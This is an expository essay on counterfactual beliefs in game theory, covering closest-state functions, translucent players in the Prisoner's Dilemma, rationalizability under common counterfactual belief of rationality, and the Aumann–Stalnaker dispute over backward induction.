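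"The same claims" means claims in Halpern and Pass's formal language, which covers the players' strategies, their rationality, what they are certain of, and what they would be certain of even if they switched. The language cannot express a plain conditional such as "if firm 1 sued, firm 2 would still cooperate", whose truth value does change when K is split. Schwarz counts a conditional as true only if its consequent holds at every state that might result. By that rule the conditional is false at K, so firm 1 must give it probability 0, although firm 1's counterfactual belief gives probability 0.98 to firm 2's cooperating. Schwarz shows that the probability from the counterfactual belief can never be lower than the probability of the conditional. After the split, the conditional is true at N and false at L, so both probabilities are 0.98.

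Someone who thinks the leak is pure chance might object that L and N misdescribe the situation, because there is no fact about whether the decision would have leaked. This is a version of the dispute between Stalnaker and Lewis about ties. It does not affect which choices are rational, because the expected payoffs depend only on the counterfactual belief, which is the same either way.

### When one switch sets off others

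If firm 1 switches to suing and the news leaks, firm 2 may switch too. In a game with more players, this second switch could lead to a third. Halpern and Pass interpret f(ω, i, s′) as the steady state that such a process reaches. Player i's strategy stays at s′ throughout, as condition 1 requires. The right side of the rationality test uses the payoffs at this steady state, and the structure does not record the steps that led there.

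Some chains of reactions never end. Suppose firm 1's switch alerts firms 2 and 3, firm 2 always copies firm 3's latest plan, and firm 3 always chooses the opposite of firm 2's. Firms 2 and 3 could keep changing their plans forever. The definition still requires f to return a state, so whoever builds the structure has to decide what would happen in the end, for instance by setting a deadline after which no firm can change its plan.

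### What would happen and what the agent believes would happen

The i in f(ω, i, s′) is the player who deviates. At each state, f gives what would in fact happen if that player deviated, not what any player believes would happen, so the players may be wrong about it. Bonanno calls these facts objective counterfactuals and the agent's beliefs about them subjective counterfactuals.

His example of the mislabelled taps shows how what would happen can differ from what the agent believes would happen. At the actual state ω the labels are wrong, but Ann is certain that she is at a different state, ω*, where they are correct. If she switched to the tap marked "cold" at ω, she would get hot water, so f sends ω to a state with hot water. At ω* the same switch would give her cold water. The formula for counterfactual belief uses only the images under f of the states Ann considers possible, and ω* is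 the only such state. She therefore believes that the tap marked "cold" would give her cold water. Her mistake is about which state she is in, since f is correct at both.

The leak example works the same way. Firm 1 would gain 1 by suing at state N and lose 99 by suing at state L. Its expected gain from suing is −1, which is not what it would get at either state. It can be rational for firm 1 to cooperate at N even though suing would have left it better off.

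An agent can also wrongly believe that her opponent's choice does not depend on hers. In an example from Bonanno, Player 1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma does not know that her opponent is a computer that copies her choice. She would do better by cooperating, since the computer would then cooperate too. But if she believes that her opponent will defect and would still defect if she cooperated, it is rational for her to defect.

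Capraro and Halpern use this distinction to explain why people often cooperate in laboratory experiments, where they play anonymously over computers and reveal nothing about their intentions. They suggest that people are used to others noticing their intentions in everyday life, and that they bring this belief into the laboratory, where it is arguably inappropriate. The explanation requires only that the players hold the belief. There is some evidence that people overestimate how transparent they are. Thomas Gilovich and colleagues found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies.

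Bonanno also describes a way to represent subjective counterfactuals directly, using a subjective selection function fᵢ. It takes a state ω and any supposition E, and returns the set of states that player i, at ω, would consider possible if she supposed E. If E is trivially true, fᵢ returns the states she actually considers possible. The function describes how she is disposed to revise her beliefs, not what would in fact happen. Ann's function would go directly from ω to a state with cold water.

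Under the usual rules for such functions, if E is compatible with what she believes, she keeps only those of her states where E is true. This resembles ordinary conditional probability, so the two approaches can disagree about the bank bailout. She may not quite rule out that the government faked it. If she then supposes that there was no bailout, fᵢ returns only states with a fake bailout, where the banks survived, whereas f also takes her from the states with a real bailout to states where the banks fail. This difference disappears for a player's own deviation, because she is certain that she will not deviate and so has no compatible states to keep.

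When all players move at once, Bonanno sees no important difference between the objective and subjective approaches. One can construct a subjective function from f by collecting the images of all the states the player considers possible. When players move in turn, he thinks the objective approach may be too restrictive. Its advantage is that all players can use the same f. If firm 1 and firm 2 disagree about whether a lawsuit would leak, they assign different probabilities to L and N but don't need separate functions.

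### What the formalism leaves open

Once f is fixed, every agent has exactly one counterfactual belief about every strategy, including strategies it is certain it will not use, so in this sense counterfactual beliefs are always well defined. But the game, the states and the agents' actual beliefs do not determine f. At each state in the four-state model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, f can map a switch by Player 1 to either of two states. This gives 2^4 = 16 possible functions for her switches alone, all of which satisfy both conditions.

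Schwarz makes the same complaint about imaging, which he considers not much of an analysis until someone specifies how to redistribute the probabilities. He gives two deliberately silly rules for supposing A. One distributes every state's probability according to the agent's conditional probabilities given A, so imaging gives the same answers as conditioning. The other uses her unconditional probabilities, so supposing A changes nothing.

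Halpern and Pass's conditions exclude both rules in general. The conditioning rule moves probability away from states where A is already true, which violates condition 2. The rule that changes nothing puts probability on states where A is false, which violates condition 1. But the conditions don't restrict how the other players behave at the image of a state where the agent is not yet playing s′, which Player 1 needs to know to choose.

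Intuitions about similarity do not always help either. Bonanno retells a web comic in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because he thinks it more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his friends, many of them level-headed and afraid of heights, went crazy at the same moment. He imagines a change in the bridge, whereas his father imagined a change in the friends.

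## What stays fixed when one agent deviates

Most game theorists assume that when one player deviates, the others carry on as before. Much of the debate over whether cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational is about this assumption.

### The independence condition

Bonanno states it as a condition on the closest-state function. For every strategy s′ that player i could switch to,

s₋ᵢ(f(ω, i, s′)) = s₋ᵢ(ω),

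so the other players' strategies are the same after the switch as before it. What matters for rationality is whether the player believes this, which means that the equation must hold at every state she considers possible. There were four ways for f to treat Player 1's defection at α and β, and only one of them meets the condition. It sends α to δ and β to γ, and gives q = 0.8, so cooperating is a mistake.

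Bonanno also has a weaker version for subjective selection functions, which requires that the strategies a player thinks the others might be using stay the same whatever she supposes about her own. He regards the two versions as essentially equivalent, which is reasonable in his models because beliefs there have no probabilities. With probabilities, the weaker version is not enough. If Player 2 would do the opposite of what he is actually going to do, Player 1 still considers both of his strategies possible when she supposes that she defects, but q drops to 0.2 and cooperating becomes rational.

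According to Bonanno, Oliver Board showed in 2006 that the rationality test using a closest-state function agrees with the traditional test exactly when players believe the stronger condition. Halpern and Pass use a slightly more demanding condition, unilateral deviation, under which both the strategies and the beliefs of the other players stay the same.

### Why the others' choices might change

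The case for independence is that the players move at the same time, so Player 2 can't react to a choice he has no way of finding out about. Bonanno quotes William Harper, who in 1988 called the assumption of causal independence "part of the idealization built into the normal form" (the payoff table), and Stalnaker, who wrote that one player's choices "cannot influence the beliefs or the actions of the other players". The same argument applies to a player who is sure, perhaps because the game is symmetric, that both of them will choose the same thing. Even if she is right, it is still causally possible for them to choose differently, and causal decision theorists hold that she should consider what her act could bring about, including outcomes she is sure will not happen.

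One objection is that real players are rarely so isolated. A decision can leak, as with the two firms, and someone who plans to defect may look guilty. Halpern and Pass mention research linking deception to bodily cues such as enlarged pupils, and Capraro and Halpern mention the "tells" that professional poker players look for. They call players who believe that others might notice a change of strategy *translucent*, and players in the usual theory *opaque*. Harper could accept this and reply that if Player 2 can react, they are playing a different game from the one in the table. I think that reply works for players who can't observe each other.

 

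But people use payoff tables for many situations in which the players can observe each other, at least a little.

The problem is harder when players reason identically, because their choices can match without any signal passing between them. Suppose the two players are identical twins who know that they think alike. Player 1 might argue that if she defected, the reasoning that led her to defect would have led her twin to defect too. Douglas Hofstadter made an argument of this kind in *Scientific American* in 1983 and called it superrationality. He argued that equally rational players in a symmetric game should expect to make the same choice, so they need to compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so they cooperate. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that the players'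 reasoning can be identical only if the game is symmetric.

Whether the twins should cooperate depends on what stays the same in the closest state where Player 1 defects. If they still reason alike there, her twin defects too. If everything except her own act stays the same, her twin still cooperates. Causal decision theorists take the second view because her act can't change how her twin reasoned.

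Bonanno offers a more modest defence of the belief "if I defect, so will you". The principles of rational belief revision require a player's beliefs under different suppositions to fit together logically, but they don't restrict what she believes about her opponent. He concludes that the belief may be far-fetched without being irrational. This is weak support for the belief, because by the same definition he also counts as rational the followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping who sold their homes because they believed the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011.

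### Influence and evidence

Two choices can be related even if neither influences the other. Bonanno quotes a 1987 example from Robert Aumann in which Players 1 and 2 may have gone to the same business school. Player 3 doesn't know what the school teaches, but thinks they will probably act alike. Player 3 would therefore learn something about Player 2 from finding out what Player 1 did. Stalnaker agrees that the causal independence of two players' choices has no bearing on whether a third party can treat one as evidence about the other.

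Bonanno asks why, if Player 3 can believe in such a correlation, Player 1 can't believe in one between her own choice and Player 2's. She can, without contradiction, but Player 3 is only predicting the choices of Players 1 and 2, whereas Player 1 is making one of them. She might be certain that she and Player 2 had the same schooling, and that people with this schooling nearly always act alike. She would then think that if she in fact defects, he probably does too. It doesn't follow that he would defect if she were to switch from cooperating to defecting, because her switching would not change his schooling.

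In a 1999 paper that Bonanno discusses, Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green asked whether the laws of nature could guarantee that two players choose alike even though neither choice affects the other. They suggested that this is possible, by analogy with pairs of particles in quantum physics whose measurements are correlated in this way, but admitted that the interpretation may be controversial. If it is right, the laws of nature rule out any state in which one twin defects alone.

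### Believing that the others would still be rational

If Player 1 expects Player 2 to react to her deviation, she should also ask whether his reaction would make sense for him. Halpern and Pass build this into a condition with infinitely many levels:

- Every player meets level 0.
- A player meets level k + 1 if she is rational and is certain that, whichever strategy she used, every other player would meet level k.

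*Common counterfactual belief of rationality* holds when everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would be rational even if she herself switched strategies, everyone believes that the others would believe this too, and so on. No player has to believe that she herself would still be rational after switching, which she could believe only if all her strategies were rational given her beliefs.

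Ordinary common belief of rationality is weaker because it constrains only what a player thinks the others are actually doing, not how she thinks they would react if she deviated.

**With unilateral deviations.** A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about opponents who are themselves choosing rationalizable strategies. Halpern and Pass prove that if f allows only unilateral deviations, players can use exactly the rationalizable strategies under common counterfactual belief of rationality. The proof has two steps:

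1. When a player considers switching, she uses the same probabilities for the others' strategies as she does now. The test of rationality is then the traditional one, so f makes no difference to it. Earlier theorems by Tan and Werlang and by Brandenburger and Dekel show that ordinary common belief of rationality allows exactly the rationalizable strategies.
2. The counterfactual version also requires the others to remain rational after she switches. Whether Player 2 is rational at a state depends only on his strategy and beliefs there, and a unilateral deviation by Player 1 changes neither. So if he is rational now, he would be rational then, and the same argument works at every level.

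In the Prisoner's Dilemma only defecting is rationalizable, since it is the best response to every belief.

If f is unrestricted, the opponent may choose differently when the agent switches strategies. A strategy is *minimax dominated* if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. This condition is much harder to meet than ordinary dominance, which compares two strategies against the same choice by the opponent.

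Iterated removal means deleting every minimax dominated strategy, then deleting any that become minimax dominated because the opponents have fewer options, and repeating until no minimax dominated strategies remain. Halpern and Pass show that the order of deletion doesn't affect the final result. They also prove that, with no restriction on f, the surviving strategies are exactly those that players can use under common counterfactual belief of rationality.

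In one direction, suppose Player 1 meets level k. She is certain that whatever she did, Player 2 would use a strategy that survives k − 1 rounds. If her strategy were minimax dominated given those strategies, its best payoff would be lower than the worst payoff of some alternative. She would expect more from switching, so she would not be rational. Her strategy therefore survives round k as well.

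For the other direction, Halpern and Pass construct a structure from the surviving strategies. Each player is certain that the others are using the surviving strategies that are best for her. If she switched, f would take her to a state where they use the surviving strategies that are worst for her new choice. Since no surviving strategy is minimax dominated, her best payoff from staying is at least as high as her worst payoff from switching, so she is rational to stay. For the same reason, everyone except the deviator is rational at the state she would reach, so the condition holds at every level.

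The players in this construction are extremely optimistic about staying and extremely pessimistic about switching. The theorem therefore shows which strategies some set of beliefs could justify, but not that players are likely to hold those beliefs.

Cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its best payoff, 2, is higher than the worst payoff from defection, 1. The same is true in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation always has a higher payoff than mutual defection. Defection also survives, so the theorem rules out neither action.

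Superrational choices also survive in every symmetric game, as Fourny (2017) proves in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*. A superrational choice s survives the first round of deletion because everyone choosing s is at least as good as everyone choosing any other option t, so the best payoff from s can't be below the worst payoff from t.

Halpern and Pass's theorem considers only alternatives that don't involve randomizing. Suppose strategy A gives a player 3 if her opponent plays left and 0 if he plays right, B gives her 0 and 3 in those cases, and C always gives her 1. Tossing a coin between A and B gives her an average of 1.5 whatever he does, which is better than C. But she can rationally choose C if she believes that he would play right if she switched to A, and left if she switched to B.

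### Announcing numbers

Halpern and Pass illustrate repeated deletion with a game in which two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who announces the larger one gets an extra 0.5. With k = 3 the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 announces 1 | Player 2 announces 2 | Player 2 announces 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 announces 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 |
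| **Player 1 announces 2** | 1.5, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2.5 |
| **Player 1 announces 3** | 1.5, 1 | 2.5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Announcing 1 yields at most 1, and announcing 2 yields at least 1.5, so the first round eliminates 1. The number 2 remains because its best payoff is 2 and announcing 3 could yield as little as 1.5. Once 1 is eliminated, announcing 3 yields at least 2.5, so the second round eliminates 2 and both players announce 3.

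The second round depends on the counterfactual part of the condition. Player 1 could justify announcing 2 if she believed that Player 2 will also announce 2, but that he would announce 1 if she switched to 3. She would then get 2 by announcing 2 and 1.5 by announcing 3. But announcing 1 is never rational for Player 2, so she can't believe this if she is certain that he would still be rational if she switched.

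Rationalizability gives the same answer here, because announcing 1 is never a best response and announcing 2 is a best response only to an opponent who is certain to announce 1. The game therefore shows how deletion works, but distinguishing the two theorems requires a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Small changes in belief

Halpern and Pass also suggest a middle course. In an ε-counterfactual structure, the probability a player assigns to any event concerning the others' strategies and beliefs can differ by at most ε between her actual and counterfactual beliefs. With ε = 0 the results are the same as for unilateral deviations, and with ε = 1 there is no restriction.

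The smallest ε at which cooperation can be rational depends on the payoffs. In Bonanno's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1 must believe that defecting would lower the probability that Player 2 cooperates by at least 0.5, so ε must be at least 0.5. For the two firms, an ε of 0.01 is enough. Independence can therefore be a bad approximation even when it is very nearly true, if the stakes are lopsided enough. Halpern and Pass left the general study of these structures to future work.

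### When players know each other's strategies

The theorems so far allow players to be wrong about each other. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by switching if the others kept theirs. Game theorists usually think of it as a case where the players have correct beliefs about what the others are doing. Capraro and Halpern define a counterpart for translucent players, the *translucent equilibrium*, in which each player has correct beliefs about the others' strategies (which may be randomized) and is rational in the sense that uses f.

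They prove a simple test for it. For every alternative to a player's strategy, there must be some response by the others that would make the alternative no better. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes, because a player who defected would get 1 instead of 2 if the other responded by defecting. Mutual defection also passes. The outcome in which only Player 1 cooperates fails, because she gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting, whatever Player 2 did.

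This test doesn't require the response to be rational. In the number game with k = 3, both players announcing 2 is a translucent equilibrium if each believes that the other would respond to an announcement of 3 by announcing 1. Halpern and Pass show that common counterfactual belief of rationality rules out such threats.

Several other theories also let one player's choice vary with another's:

- **Program equilibrium.** In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 theory, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. Two players can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by submitting a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Halpern and Pass note that each program must be known to both players, and that a program can punish in ways that hurt its own player. Such programs could make both players announce 2 in the number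 game, by announcing 1 against any other program.
- **Dependency equilibrium.** Wolfgang Spohn gives each player a separate belief about the opponent for each of her own actions, in the form of conditional probabilities. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one of his equilibria. As Bonanno reports, Spohn insists that the players need not believe that they influence each other. They believe that their decisions may have a common cause.
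- **Salcedo's conjectures.** In 2013 Salcedo put conditional beliefs of the same form into the definition of rationalizability, independently of Halpern and Pass. He arrived at the same surviving strategies, so their result does not depend on using a closest-state function.
- **Perfect prediction.** Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, assumes that in every possible world all players are rational and know each other's strategies. His method repeatedly deletes outcomes that give some player less than she could guarantee herself, given the outcomes still left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes where only one player cooperates. A player who cooperates is now sure of 2, which removes mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

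Fourny's assumption is stronger than common counterfactual belief of rationality, because it requires the deviator to be rational after deviating as well. He calls it "outrageously unrealistic", but adds that the players only need to believe they predict each other perfectly. His method applies to games without ties and deletes every outcome in some of them.

### Cooperation in the laboratory

Capraro and Halpern indirectly examine whether people believe that others would react to a change in their plans. They compare their theory with published experiments on four games. In each game, everyone does better if all cooperate than in the only Nash equilibrium.

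| Game | What it means to cooperate | Experimenters find more cooperation when |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | paying a cost to benefit the other player | the benefit is larger or the cost smaller |
| Traveler's Dilemma | claiming the maximum for damaged luggage, although the lower claimant gets a bonus and the higher one a penalty | the bonus and penalty are smaller |
| Public Goods game | putting all one's money into a pool that grows and is then split equally | the return is higher or there are more players |
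| Bertrand competition | charging the highest price, although only the cheapest sellers make a sale | there are fewer sellers or the minimum price is lower |

Capraro and Halpern give the player the same beliefs as in their Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, now about each of the others separately: p is the probability of cooperating, and d the probability of detecting her deviation. In the Public Goods game, let each dollar in the pool pay ρ to every player. Contributing a dollar costs her 1 − ρ, after her own share of the return. If she kept the dollar, she would expect dp(N − 1) fewer contributors among the other N − 1 players, and would lose ρ for each. She should therefore contribute if

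dpρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 0.5, p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, this requires at least 11 players. A larger group makes cooperation easier to justify because more people might react. The effect is the opposite in Bertrand competition, because a seller who charges the highest price earns something only if every other seller charges it too, which has probability p^(N − 1).

If a population includes players with every combination of d and p, the theory reproduces all the patterns in the table, which several rival theories fail to do. For example, one standard model of error-prone choice never predicts more than 50% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an experiment with a benefit ten times the cost found close to 80%. However, Capraro and Halpern already knew the patterns they were explaining, and they acknowledge that a model by Charness and Rabin fits those patterns equally well. In that model,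 players care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, and need no unusual beliefs about deviations.

To separate the two theories, Capraro and Halpern use an experiment in which one person decides who gains a sum of money and who loses it. About 25% gave the money away, which Charness and Rabin's model does not predict. Capraro and Halpern suggest that these people thought their social group might find out and approve. This is a reasonable guess, but it concerns a belief about how the group would react. The other person in the experiment has no choice to make, so the result is not evidence about whether people expect an opponent's choice to change with theirs.

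Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, 63% of people defected when they did not know the other player's choice, and 90% when they did. Translucency explains the difference, since a player who already knows the other's choice has no reason to fear that he will react to her deviation. A theory that changes only the payoffs has more trouble explaining it. If a player would defect whether she learned that the other had cooperated or defected, she should also defect when she doesn't know which he chose, unless she thinks that his choice depends on hers.

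Shafir and Tversky's explanation was "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their reasoning influenced the other player while knowing that it does not. Capraro and Halpern see their theory as one way to formalize this. But unlike a quasi-magical thinker, someone who fears detection believes in a causal influence, so the 37% who cooperated could be evidence for either explanation. Capraro and Halpern proposed measuring d directly, by finding out how translucent people believe they are. They also made two predictions that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested: people should cooperate more in the Traveler's Dilemma when the range of possible claims is wider, and more in Bertrand competition when the highest price is further above the lowest.

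## What a deviation implies about the agent's later behaviour

When players choose once and at the same time, nobody acts after seeing a deviation. In a game played in steps, the others may see a deviation, and the deviator may move again. The others then have to predict what she will do next, and a player considering a deviation has to predict what they would conclude from it.

### Reasoning from the end

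Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. At each branching point one player chooses a branch, and every path through the tree ends in a payoff for each player. In a game of perfect information, players see all earlier moves. A player's strategy specifies a choice at every point where that player moves, including points the game cannot reach if the player follows the strategy.

*Backward induction* solves a game by working back from the end. It starts at a point where every choice ends the game, finds the best choice for the player who moves there, and replaces the point with the payoffs of that choice. It repeats this until it reaches the start. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) illustrates some consequences with a six-move version of Robert Rosenthal's centipede game. Two players, Alice and Bob, take turns, and each can stop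 the game or continue.

| | Alice stops at 1 | Bob stops at 2 | Alice stops at 3 | Bob stops at 4 | Alice stops at 5 | Bob stops at 6 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice gets** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| **Bob gets** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Bob stops at point 6 because he prefers a payoff of 6 to one of 5. Alice therefore gets 5 by stopping at point 5 and only 4 by continuing, so she stops too. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so Alice stops at once and gets 1, although each player would get at least 5 if nobody stopped.

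The appeal of backward induction is that it rules out empty threats. In the Ultimatum game, Player 1 proposes how to divide 100 units, and Player 2 accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. Suppose she plans to reject anything less than 50, and he offers 50. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But if he offered 40, she would get 40 by accepting and nothing by rejecting, so she would have no reason to carry out her threat. Backward induction leaves only the equilibria where he keeps 99 or 100. (In experiments, people often do something else.)

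To rule out the threat, one has to say what Player 2 would do at a point the game doesn't reach. In the Ultimatum game this is easy, because her choice ends the game and she needs no beliefs about anyone's later behaviour. In the centipede game Bob does need such beliefs. If he gets to move at point 2, Alice has just made a move that backward induction rules out. Suppose he now thinks she will continue again at point 3 with probability r. If he continues and plans to stop at point 4, he expects 4r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 3r. Stopping now gives him 2, so he should continue if r is above 1/3. But if he would continue, deviating is better for Alice, because she can get 3 by continuing once and then stopping, instead of 1 by stopping at once.

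The economist Ken Binmore raised doubts about backward induction in 1987. His main claim was that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction after someone had departed from it, and he later wrote in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that this had become generally accepted. Experts disagreed about whether rational players would depart from it in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* attributes this disagreement to different views about how players should change their beliefs when they see an unexpected move.

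### Two opposite theorems

In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern recalls a round table at a 1998 conference on rationality and knowledge. Robert Aumann stated the theorem that, in games of perfect information, common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution. Robert Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. Both seemed to be using the same definitions. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A player is *substantively rational* if, for every point where she moves, she would act rationally if the game reached that point.

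Halpern traced the conflict to the "if" in that definition. His example is a game with three moves, which Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, work through in detail:

1. Alice stops, and both get 2, or she continues.
2. Bob stops, and both get 1, or he continues.
3. Alice stops, and both get 0, or she continues, and both get 3.

By backward induction, everyone continues and both get 3. Nobody even has a conflict of interest, since the two payoffs are always equal. The model has five states:

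| State | Alice's first choice | Bob's choice | Alice's last choice | States Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | continue | 1 |
| 2 | continue | stop | continue | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | continue | stop | stop | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | continue | continue | continue | 4 |
| 5 | continue | continue | stop | 5 |

Alice always knows which state she is in. This model doesn't use probabilities, so a choice counts as irrational only if the player is certain that an alternative would give a higher payoff.

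At state 1 Alice stops at once and both players get 2. The closest-state function now takes a state and a point in the game, and returns the closest state where the game reaches that point. It has to meet three conditions:

- **F1.** The game reaches the point at the closest state.
- **F2.** If the game already reaches the point, the closest state is the present one.
- **F3.** From that point on, everyone's strategy is the same at the closest state as at the present one.

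Starting from state 1, these conditions leave only one candidate for each unreached point. If the game reached Bob's point, the players would be at state 2, and if it reached Alice's last point, they would be at state 4. One can now check whether each choice is rational where the player would make it:

- Alice's first choice is rational. She knows that Bob would stop, so she would get 1 by continuing and gets 2 by stopping.
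- Bob's choice is rational at state 2. He would get 1 by stopping. By continuing he would get 3 if Alice continued at the end and 0 if she stopped, and he considers both possible.
- Alice's last choice is rational at state 4, where she takes 3 instead of 0.

So both players are substantively rational at state 1. Both also consider only state 1 possible there, so their rationality is common knowledge. Yet Alice stops at once, and each player's payoff is 1 lower than it could have been.

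Bob's reaction keeps her from continuing. At state 1 he is certain that she would continue at the end, but if she surprised him by continuing at the start, he would no longer be certain. His doubt would be unfounded, because at state 2 she does continue at the end, but she can't count on his knowing that. His strategy is the same at states 1 and 2, so her deviation meets the independence condition that game theorists impose on simultaneous games, but it is not unilateral, because his beliefs change.

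### Two rules for the closest state

Aumann judges Bob by the beliefs he holds at state 1. In that state, Bob is certain that Alice would continue at the end, so he expects his plan to stop to earn him 1 instead of 3, and he is not substantively rational. State 1 is therefore not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem. Stalnaker judges Bob by the beliefs he would hold if he had to move.

We can also express the disagreement as two rules for choosing the closest state. If we add a sixth state with the same strategies as state 2, but where Bob is certain that Alice will continue at the end, conditions F1 to F3 allow either state 2 or state 6 as the closest state to state 1. Aumann's reading requires state 6, where stopping is irrational for Bob, while Stalnaker's allows either.

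Halpern captures Aumann's reading with a fourth condition:

- **F4.** Whatever a player considers possible at the closest state, about how everyone would play from that point on, he also considers possible at the present state.

F4 allows Bob to become more certain after a surprise, but not to acquire new doubts. It rules out state 2, where he has come to suspect that Alice would stop at the end. With F1 to F4 in place, common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction in every game of perfect information where all the outcomes have different payoffs. Pacuit and Roy give the general proof, and in the three-move game it runs as follows:

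1. If the game reached Alice's last point, she would be rational there, so she would continue. By F3 this is already part of her strategy. It holds at every state that the players consider possible, since her rationality is common knowledge.
2. If the game reached Bob's point, F4 would allow him to consider only the continuations he considers possible now. Alice continues at the end in all of them, so he would get 3 by continuing and 1 by stopping. He would therefore continue.
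3. Alice knows this. She expects 3 from continuing at the start and 2 from stopping, so she continues.

Both theorems are therefore correct, and the remaining dispute is whether Bob's doubt at state 2 is reasonable. I think the three-move game is a poor example of reasonable doubt. Before the game, Bob believes that Alice is rational and that she expects him to stop. If she then continues, he has to give up one of these beliefs. At state 2 he has begun to doubt her rationality, but he could conclude that she expected him to continue, which would make her move a sensible attempt to get 3. Someone who planned to continue at first and stop at the end could get at most 1, and would have done better to stop at the start. If Bob weighs payoffs by their probabilities, the mere possibility that Alice is irrational also isn't enough to justify stopping. He would have to think it at least 2/3 likely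 that she would stop at the end.

The more charitable interpretation follows from a policy that game theorists call *strong belief* in rationality, which is to keep believing that a player is rational until her behaviour contradicts it. Pacuit and Roy describe this policy as the basis of the dominant view, citing work by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi. If the players are rational and there is common strong belief in their rationality, the backward induction outcome follows, even though they can revise their beliefs. Without such a policy, common knowledge of rationality still allows them to be suspicious of a player who deviates.

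### What a move causes and what it reveals

At state 1, Bob knows that if Alice continued at the start, she would also continue at the end. But if he saw her continue at the start, he would not be sure that she would continue at the end. It is easy to confuse the conditional he knows, which is about what Alice would do, with one about how he would revise his beliefs if she surprised him. Inferring what he would believe after the surprise from what he knows now requires an extra assumption, such as F4.

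Stalnaker wanted to keep causal and evidential reasoning apart. A player who deliberates has to consider both what her choices would cause and how the others' possible actions would change her beliefs. His explicit warning against confusing the two kinds of reasoning concerns a different problem, which arises in games with three or more players. In the business-school example, Player 3 treats one opponent's choice as evidence about another's. Some definitions of a rationalizable strategy forbid this, and Stalnaker thought that only someone who confused the two kinds of reasoning would forbid it in general.

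The distinction between cause and evidence matters more when one player moves twice. Alice's first move need not cause her last one, but both reflect the same aims and ability to reason, so Bob has better grounds for treating the first as evidence about the last than if two strangers had made them. He can still expect the backward induction choice from her if he thinks she merely slipped, but not if he thinks she reasons badly or wants something he hasn't understood. He can't work out which explanation is right from the payoffs and the game tree.

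Stalnaker also objected to models in which players can be certain only of what is true. In such a model, nobody has a belief that a surprise could overturn, and nobody could be certain that another player is rational unless that player's rationality were a necessary truth. He preferred to model beliefs that can be false, together with a policy for revising them.

### Strategies as unexplained facts

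In the three-move model, Bob's strategy at state 1 is to stop, although he never moves there. Samet (1993), in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, complained that the standard models don't explain what makes it true that he would stop. His example is the three-move game without its last choice. Alice can stop for 2 each, and if she continues, Bob can stop for 1 each or continue for 3 each.

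Suppose a model has a single state, in which Alice's and Bob's strategies are both to stop. In that state, "if the game reaches Bob's turn, he stops" is true and "if the game reaches Bob's turn, he continues" is false. But the game never reaches Bob's turn, so he neither stops nor continues, and every part of both sentences is false. Nothing that happens in the model makes one sentence true and the other false. They differ only because whoever built the model specified that Bob's strategy is to stop.

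This makes it hard to explain Alice's behaviour. Bob does nothing at all in the model, so there is no irrational act for her to know about, and we can't say that she stops because she knows he would act irrationally if he got to move. Aumann avoids the difficulty by calling strategies, rather than acts, rational or irrational. Samet notes that this amounts to criticising Bob for something that involves no behaviour and doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

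In Samet's own models, a state specifies only the moves the players actually make. Each player also has hypotheses about what he would know if the game reached a given point, and Samet gives axioms for this hypothetical knowledge. A player's strategy consists of his hypotheses about his own choices. He is irrational only at a point the game reaches, and only if, for some payoff x, he knows his act will give him less than x and thinks another act would give him at least x.

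With these definitions, common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction. Alice can stop because she thinks that Bob would stop if she continued, and since Bob never acts, he is not irrational. The implication still fails if everyone also knows that Bob thinks he would choose rationally, because Alice can know this and still think that he would do something else.

What does suffice is a chain of hypotheses along the tree. In the centipede game, Alice is rational at point 1. She thinks that if she continued, Bob would be rational at point 2. She also thinks that if she continued, Bob would think that if he continued, she would be rational at point 3, and so on to point 6. Samet calls this *common hypothesis of node rationality* (a node is a point in the tree). Despite the name, it depends only on the hypotheses of the player who moves first. He proves two theorems about it:

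- If there is common hypothesis of node rationality, the players follow the backward induction path.
- In that case there is also common hypothesis, for every point off the path, that if the game reached it, not all the players would be rational.

In the centipede game, Alice thinks that Bob would stop at point 2, so by continuing at point 1 she would knowingly take 0 instead of 1. If the game reached point 2, she would therefore have been irrational at point 1. Yet the players also suppose that she would be rational at point 3 if the game got there, because they expect every future choice to be rational, whatever mistakes came before it.

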